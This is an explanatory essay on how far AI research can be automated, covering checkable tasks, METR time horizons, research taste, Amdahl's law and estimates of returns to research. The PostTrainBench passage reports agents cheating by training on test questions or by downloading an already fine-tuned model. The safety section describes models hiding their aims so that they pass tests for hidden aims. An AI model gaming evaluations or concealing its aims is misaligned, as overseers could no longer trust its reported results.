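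Proofs and explanations in mathematics offer one of the best comparisons, because the same models write both. Aaronson (2026) relates in *Shtetl-Optimized* that Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without saying why it applied, and scattered its main claims throughout the text. Although Lean could check the proof, no program could grade how well a mathematician would understand it.

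This may show haste more than inability. OpenAI released hundreds of papers on one day, and when Moshkovitz asked Astra to state two of the central claims properly, it assembled them from different parts of the paper. Two days after the Riemann proof was announced, Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI tools to write a 265-page guide to it, but that draft still rests on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. Such gaps matter a great deal to the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, who argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight. If they are right, AI is ahead only in the part of mathematics that Lean can check.

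Claude was also bad at predicting its own success. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within 40 days, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters also failed to predict the proof, and a single forecast is weak evidence about anyone's skill. More broadly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, because such events involve so much chance that good forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

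Smith suspects that everyday judgement has a similar ceiling. AI may become much better than Tao at mathematics without becoming much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch. On physical work, he observes that few people expected AI to reach mathematicians before truck drivers, and that the United States has slightly more long-distance trucking jobs than it had a decade ago. But the number of jobs depends on law, cost and caution as well as on what machines can do.

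### Persuasion, hurricanes and driving

AI has also surpassed people at some tasks that no proof checker can grade. One is persuasion, which depends on reading another person and is very different from writing a Lean proof. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

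Weather forecasting is a different sort of exception. AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. According to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to early September, by as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead.

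Smith uses chaos to explain why intelligence might have limits. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in predicting the future, so a smarter forecaster may gain very little. Hurricanes are partly chaotic, but DeepMind's model still improved hurricane forecasts by a day. Hurricane forecasting must have some limit, but people had not reached it, and they may also be wrong about how close they are to the limits in other domains.

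Driverless cars have improved more slowly, over many years. The robotaxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from November, also reports that California had just barred the cars from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure. So the cars can be much safer than people on average and still handle an unusual situation worse than most drivers would.

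### Formal proof, cheap feedback or plentiful data?

We can use these cases to compare three explanations of where AI does well. Its success might depend on formal proof, on any feedback that is quick and easy to get, or just on having a lot of data. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Task | Formal proof | Quick, cheap feedback | Plentiful data | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
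| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes | At first no, since few proofs existed in Lean | Has solved problems that defeated experts |
| Forecasting a hurricane's path | No | Yes, within days | Yes, from decades of weather records | Better than the official forecast |
| Persuading someone to donate | No | Yes, if someone records the donations | Plenty of text, but little on what worked | Better than professionals |
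| Driving | No | Partly, because serious crashes are rare | Yes, at great expense | Fewer injury crashes, but trouble with rare events |
| Explaining a new proof | No | No | Yes, in textbooks and papers | Apparently worse than a good human author |
| Forecasting elections | No | No, because results come months later | No, because few elections are alike | Probably no clear lead |

Feedback that is easy to get fits the pattern best. Formal proof is not the dividing line, since AI does well at three tasks in the table without it. Data alone does not explain the pattern either. Models have read countless clear explanations of proofs and still explain their own badly, while AlphaProof began with few Lean problems and made up for the shortage with constant feedback. Easy feedback is a broader condition than the first claim in the chain, which requires a program to do the grading. It includes tasks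 such as persuasion, where the grade comes from what people do.

Six hand-picked tasks cannot settle the matter. Progress also depends on how much effort developers put into training for a task, which may be why progress on the coding benchmark WeirdML did not speed up. It depends too on how much room there is for improvement, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. For example, quick feedback on a coin toss would not help anyone predict the next one.

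The exceptions also come from different kinds of AI. DeepMind's hurricane model and Waymo's driving system are specialised, and each learned from data in its own field. Neither can prove a theorem or write a training algorithm, so they are weak evidence of how broad a single model's abilities are. Persuasion is better evidence, because persuasive systems are built on language models, which also write code and proofs.

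### The measurement trap

All this evidence shares a weakness. A good benchmark needs answers that are quick and reliable to grade, and such answers also make a task suitable for reinforcement learning. AI's progress is therefore easiest to see in the areas where one would expect it to be fastest. If AI were improving just as quickly at giving advice or running meetings, the published scores might not show it.

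Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its study of acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure of ability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and tested how well each predicted later results. A pair of straight lines best described the three measures that sped up, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving faster. But at around the same time in 2024, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power for each answer, and had them write out their reasoning. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes, so it does not show that automatic checks caused the acceleration.

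Epoch AI would like more benchmarks from outside mathematics and programming. Even the lack of acceleration on WeirdML is weak evidence, because the benchmark covers only about a year of models from before the change, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

Human judges can grade other kinds of work, but their disagreements make progress look smaller. Suppose a model's explanations are better than a human author's 60% of the time, and a year later 70% of the time. If judges recognise the better explanation only 70% of the time, they will prefer the model's in 54% of comparisons in the first year and 58% in the second. The ten-point improvement would appear as four points, and researchers would need six or seven times as many comparisons to detect it as they would with perfect judges. In mathematics, where Lean makes almost no mistakes, the measured improvement would be close to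 the full ten points.

The trap can also make AI look better than it is. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure of task length uses only tasks that a program can score, and that most of these involve no other people, scarce resources or severe penalties for mistakes. When METR looked separately at the half of its tasks that most resembled messy real work, no model then available succeeded on more than 30%. Those models dated from 2025 or before, and METR reported in November 2026 that newer ones are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Still, a high score on tidy tasks exaggerates AI's lead if AI fails at the messy part of the same job.

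Part of the apparent lag in other areas is real, and part is probably missing evidence. Mathematicians can see without a benchmark that AI explains its proofs badly. But missing evidence can also hide a strength, as with persuasion, which looks impossible to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues measured it by counting money and found that the AI was ahead. A similar test for explanations would have to check whether readers could later use a proof in their own work, which could take months of experts' time for each paper.

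## How much of AI research can be checked by machine, and so automated?

The software loop needs AI that can do AI research, and a program can grade only some of that work. OpenAI uses a classification from Epoch AI to divide its research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), in every phase its researchers used AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, more in August than in January. But high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

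Most phases contain some tasks that are easy to grade and others that are hard. The table lists narrower tasks, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Task | How one can grade it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Making low-level code run faster | Time it, and compare its output with the old code's | It fails on rare inputs that nobody tested |
| Training a small model to a given level of accuracy in less time | Time it | The gain disappears in a larger model |
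| Fine-tuning a model to a higher benchmark score | Run the benchmark | The model has trained on the test questions |
| Debugging | Run the program again | Some bugs cause no visible failure |
| Designing and interpreting experiments | Measure how much computing power it takes to reach a given result | One lucky experiment looks like skill |
| Predicting what will work at large scale | Train the large model | Each answer takes months and costs a fortune |
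| Choosing what to measure | Ask experts | They disagree, and later results may not settle who was right |
| Setting a research direction | Wait to see what comes of it | Nobody learns what the other directions would have produced |

An AI system can practise speeding up code thousands of times a day and get a grade each time. But if a leading model takes three months to train, a company that trains such models one after another learns what works at full size only four times a year.

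### Faster code and higher scores

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how AI can take over the work that is easiest to check by machine. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes (Novikov et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve sped up one routine used in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. AI had therefore sped up the training of its own successor, but only slightly, because the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

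Training a small model quickly is almost as easy to grade. METR (2026) analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas that METR's researcher rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a new software library, made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it about 1.5 times faster again.

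AI agents shared the credit for four of the records, and all four ideas were shallow or moderate in depth. Most of the speed-up came from ideas of that kind, so an AI without deep ideas could still be very useful. But four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and nobody knows how closely people guided the agents or how often the agents failed.

It is also unclear how much of the speed-up would carry over to a leading model, which is far larger. One of the deeper ideas, a new method for adjusting a model during training called Muon, later helped to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But the contest's timings could not show in advance which ideas would carry over to larger models.

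Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning in *PostTrainBench*. They gave agents ten hours on one chip to improve a small base model's score on a chosen benchmark. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers. The developers had far more time and computing power, but they were also aiming for a general-purpose model. In one case, on a test of using software tools, an agent's model scored 89% and the developers' version 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model somebody else had already fine-tuned.

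Those agents date from early 2026 or before, and newer models are better at this sort of work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. The study was only a pilot, but it suggests that a newer model can nearly double a researcher's speed on a checkable task.

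### How long a task can AI complete?

To compare such different tasks on one scale, METR estimates how long each one takes a human expert. As it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, but it will fail about half of such tasks.

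In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

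METR also gave models tasks that are harder to score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But designing a good test means choosing what to measure, and a company that chose badly could spend months improving the wrong thing.

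The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

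Some doublings of AI's time horizon also represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth since 2025 more impressive than the same number of doublings in earlier years.

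### Work inside the companies

Benchmark tasks are tidier than the work that researchers give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). However, the mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

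A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October results, crosses 50% success at a task length of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reports for public models. It crosses 80% at about a quarter of an hour.

Ramez Naam thinks such gaps discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, estimates derived from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Like Witkin, he blames the benchmarks' bias towards tasks that a program can score. The gaps may also arise because some real tasks are impossible. A researcher who asks an agent to make a new method work may not know whether anyone could, whereas benchmark designers can leave such tasks out.

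The results also varied by type of work. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Checkability alone would suggest the opposite. Engineers can time the software that runs models and compare its output with the old version's, while monitoring a large training run takes rules of thumb and quick decisions, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

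A good automatic check makes it easier to train AI on a task, but the task can still be hard. For example, software that serves a leading model probably has to coordinate many chips, so a change in one place can cause trouble in another. Watching for familiar warning signs may be fairly routine by comparison.

AI agents also have a mixed record at debugging. OpenAI's staff say agents are excellent at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and one team no longer holds sessions to help colleagues with them. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Many research bugs are hard to notice because they don't crash the program and only make the results slightly worse. In the NanoGPT contest, for example, the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months before an AI agent noticed.

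At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that the share had passed 90% by that month. But Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26% of its research and development work in August. Claude counted as leading if it completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision.

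So people still led about three-quarters of the work at a company where AI wrote nearly all the code. The estimate of Claude's share relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and that share is rising quickly, from under 1% in February. Unlike OpenAI's figure, it isn't a success rate. Claude might lead only a quarter of the work because it fails at the rest or because nobody has yet asked it to do more.

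### Research taste

Researchers use "research taste" to mean the skill of choosing good problems, designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions. People usually cite it when asked what humans will still do once AI writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the experimental part of this skill in *TasteVal*.

Researchers gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model could not write experiment code itself, so it described each experiment to a separate coding agent, which ran it on a single chip and reported the results. The model then chose the next experiment, and could use up to 40 hours of chip time in all. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the researchers compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

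The main score measures how efficiently a model uses experiments. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2, because its better choices helped as much as doubling the chip's speed would have. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of what the experts cost. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems.

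The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, as AI has learned to reach expert results with far less experimentation. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored efficiency and scored only the quality of the final result, they found no acceleration, with the score doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

These findings weaken the idea that taste will remain a human skill. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model, the estimated chance that better taste alone would produce a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive substitution, because it assumes that taste on their eight problems is the same as taste at a leading AI company. They deliberately chose problems that are easy to grade and give quick feedback, and the models never had to decide which problems were worth working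 on.

*rTaste* (2026) gives agents more freedom by having them read a paper and decide what to test. It also cites earlier studies in which agents were overconfident about their own work, even on coding tasks with clear criteria for success. Overconfidence would be a serious weakness in a research director, who has to drop most ideas before anyone has tested them properly.

OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement. In interviews, they credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about the main training run for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

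### Why safety research is the hard case

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and some of it is as checkable as any other AI research. For example, researchers can measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by counting how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They can then try many remedies and keep those that lower the count.

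AI already does this kind of safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

But the most worrying failures may not show up in any count. A model that hides its aims well will pass a test for hidden aims, so a better score could mean that the model is safer or that it has become better at hiding. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that this may make safety harder to accelerate than capabilities.

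AI also seems to find it difficult to decide which safety projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

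Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang (2026) tested three of them in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two scored near chance and one below it. However, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, *TASTE* compares models with the experts' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked. A model that was right where the experts were wrong would lose marks. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models disagree with safety experts than that their judgement is bad.

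### What if AI speeds up only the checkable part?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 80 days of that work tenfold. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI-assisted part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

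$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

and however large $s$ becomes, it stays below $1/(1-p)$.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The same arithmetic explains why AlphaEvolve's faster routine saved so little training time. Safety research could fall behind capabilities research for the same reason. If AI made 80% of capabilities research ten times faster but did the same for only 40% of safety research, capabilities research would speed up 3.6 times and safety research only 1.6 times.

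The share of work that AI leads is too low a value for $p$ in this limit, because AI also helps with work that people lead. Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic. Using that share for $p$ gives a maximum speed-up of 1.35, but The Rundown AI reports that METR measured progress there on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate.

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes every project needs the same mix of tasks. A researcher with ten ideas that each take a week to program has to think hard about which one to try. If AI can program each idea in an hour, she can test all ten and skip most of the thinking. She has replaced work that is hard to check with work that is easy to check, but she has to run ten experiments instead of one.

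Reorganising can also create work for people. On October 7, the day after OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If agents produce papers and code changes at that rate, somebody has to find out which are wrong, and that could be slow for work without a Lean proof. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

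The share of the work that AI can speed up can also keep rising. If the part it can't speed up fell from 20% to 10%, the limit on the overall speedup would double from 5 times to 10, and at 5% it would reach 20. If that part halved every year, the limit would double every year, even though people would always have something left to do. This kind of bottleneck only stops the acceleration if some part of the work can't be automated for a long time.

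Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found in July 2026 that fast enough automation could in principle set off an intelligence explosion despite the bottlenecks, according to Chan and colleagues. In the 2026 model, AI automates research on both software and hardware, so the result is weaker support for an explosion driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

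Tom Davidson, one of the four, has since become more confident that AI will automate the whole job. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that METR's study of Anthropic made him expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but made him only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, because that depends on how much progress the extra research labour would bring.

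### Lambert's brakes

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that automation will go as far as it does in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI makes AI research a hundred times faster and then faster still. He gave his reasons in a 2025 response, *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects.

Lambert argued that AI research is hard to check fully by machine because it is not a closed system. The systems that most outclassed people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that contained everything relevant to their task. In AI research, a program can grade how accurately a model predicts text or how quickly it gets through its training data, but Lambert did not think these were what limited progress. Researchers also look through the data, develop intuitions, and sometimes start a big training run on a hunch.

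Lambert gives an example from his work on a model called Tülu 3. A small set of artificial examples meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics, which he calls a lucky find. An AI system that kept adjusting the training data to raise the model's instruction-following score would have had no reason to look for an improvement in mathematics.

In the comments, a reader who thinks a rapid software-only explosion is likely agreed that automating the programming would not be enough. *AI 2027* assumes that superhuman programmers would speed up AI research about fivefold, but the reader expected closer to threefold. The much larger speed-ups come later in the scenario, from AI that is better than people at the whole job, including the messy parts that Lambert describes.

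The reader suggested several ways for AI to learn those parts. Developers could reward a model when its idea improves a small model, train it to predict the results of training runs, or hope that skill at checkable research carries over to the rest. The reader guessed that people working without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips would need three to ten years to get from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman AI researcher. In support, the reader noted that the field took only about a decade to get from AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, to GPT-4, but acknowledged that much of that progress came from using more chips.

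Lambert replied that research had sped up because of computing power more than ability, and he doubted that gains in programming would give models scientific reasoning or intuition. He told another commenter that AI could surely generate better ideas than people, but that the ideas would be useless if it could not tell which were good.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of the reader's view. The best models now choose experiments more efficiently than experts, at least when someone else has set the problem and results come back quickly. OpenAI's researchers also say AI contributed insights as well as code to their latest model. Lambert has shifted his position too, and now expects superhuman engineers within a few years.

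His objection is harder to answer for the largest decisions. He doubted that optimising narrow scores would ever have led anyone to try training GPT-3, a 2020 language model far larger than its predecessors. An AI system could learn from thousands of small experiments, but there have been very few decisions of that size, so it would have to apply what it learned from the small experiments to the large decisions. Neither *TasteVal* nor METR's tasks test whether it can.

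## Would fully automated research accelerate or run into diminishing returns?

Suppose Lambert is wrong, and AI takes over every part of AI research, from choosing a direction to debugging code, and never has to wait for chips to run an experiment. Progress would speed up at once, because a company could put millions of automated researchers to work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. They guess that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

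That jump happens only once. The third claim in the chain, that the automated workforce overcomes diminishing returns, depends on whether each later doubling comes sooner than the last. If the doublings take longer and longer, the acceleration won't last, but early progress could still be large. For example, if the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

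### More researchers, harder ideas

Eth and Davidson illustrate the problem with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. But the easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. The two researchers together write two papers a month, so progress accelerates if the next doubling takes fewer than four papers and slows if it takes more.

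| | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fades | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress is steady | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but the number of researchers doubles from one row to the next. Progress therefore accelerates as long as the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two.

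### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones wrote this contest as an equation in 1995, to describe how research drives economic growth. Chan and colleagues use a simple version for AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software quality, meaning how much AI capability or labour a given amount of computing power yields, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it improves. $E$ is the amount of research labour.

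The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they are only 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0, a fixed group of researchers can improve software by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage improvement the group can make in a year.

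Once research is fully automated, the workforce grows in step with software quality, so we can write $E = kA$, where $k$ is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

When $A$ doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by $2^{\beta}$. So growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller, and continues at a constant percentage rate if they are equal.

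Researchers usually state the condition for fully automated research to accelerate as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research effort. Roughly, $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If $r$ is 2, doubling the total research doubles software quality twice, which makes the workforce four times as large, so the next doubling of research comes sooner. If $r$ is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41%, and the next doubling of research takes longer.

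### One case that accelerates and one that fades

Chan and colleagues work through an example with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which are averages from three areas of AI research. This makes $r$ about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

The example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of AI training. The next three doublings take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The example begins at today's speed, so it leaves out the initial jump from adding millions of automated researchers.

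Suppose instead that $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 1, so that $r$ is 0.7. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^{-0.3}$, or 0.81, so the next doubling takes 23% longer. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the next three take about 5.5, 6.8 and 8.4 months. Nine doublings take almost nine years, compared with a little over three at a constant pace.

The accelerating case relies on a strangely high $\lambda$ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated any work and each made the others more productive. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of studies from other fields that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, which would put $\lambda$ below 1.

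If $\lambda$ is too high but $r$ is right, research still accelerates, only more slowly. The table keeps $r$ at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 87% | 32 months |

The same is true when $r$ is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last when $r$ is 0.7, because they set $\lambda$ to 1, which makes $\beta$ about 1.43. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 and $\beta$ at 1, each doubling takes only 23% longer.

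Published papers also use different notation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses $r$ for $1 + \lambda - \beta$, the power to which $A$ is raised in the equation for $dA/dt$ once research is fully automated. His $r$ is easy to confuse with $\lambda/\beta$, because both must be above 1 for growth to accelerate and they are equal when $\beta$ is 1. But if $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is one third, $\lambda/\beta$ is 3 and Ord's $r$ is 1.67. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write $\varphi$ (phi) for $1-\beta$. Their condition $\varphi + \lambda > 1$, which applies when labour can easily replace compute, is the same as $\lambda > \beta$.

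### How do researchers estimate r?

Nobody has fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate $r$ from periods when people did the work. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of a field's results by the growth rate of its research effort. If software quality doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, $r$ is 2. This works only if software has improved at a steady rate, because a steady rate means the growing workforce exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

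Eth and Davidson estimate $r$ for computer algorithms in general. In a study of many types of algorithm, the typical one became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. From these two rates, they estimate that $r$ is about 4, but they warn that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

Other methods use more of the historical record than two average growth rates. Erdil and colleagues apply several of them to Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually good records of its progress from 2013 to 2024. They estimate $r$ at 0.83, which suggests that fully automated chess research would run into diminishing returns, although the margin of error extends just above 1. For many fields, the data are too poor to show even that more research led to faster progress.

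The estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, and compared it with estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared the growth of AI companies' staff with the fall in computation needed to get the same performance from AI.

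| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI efficiency, mainly in running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) | Tadepalli |

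Language models, the most relevant of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, are the only field in the table whose whole range is above 1. The ranges are wide enough to include very different outcomes. For reinforcement learning, each doubling of software quality would take about six times as much research as the last at the bottom of the range, but only about 1.3 times as much at the top.

The studies' agreement is also less independent than the table might suggest. Ho and Whitfill use a statistical method from the earlier paper by Erdil and colleagues, which Ho co-wrote, and both studies came from Epoch AI.

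Eth and Davidson's earlier reading of the evidence also relied on Epoch AI's work. They collected central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 0.8 for chess. Estimates for two kinds of general problem-solving software were 1.1 and 3.5. They thought these figures left out gains that could make the true value up to several times higher, and their best guess for AI was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, so their evidence for acceleration is much stronger if experiments are unlimited.

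### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) showed that maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research in fields as different as computer chips, farming and drug development. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

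This is strong evidence that $\beta$ is above 0, but it doesn't show that $r$ is below 1. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which makes $r$ close to 5. Eth and Davidson give historical estimates of $r$ of about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, though they think these may be somewhat too high.

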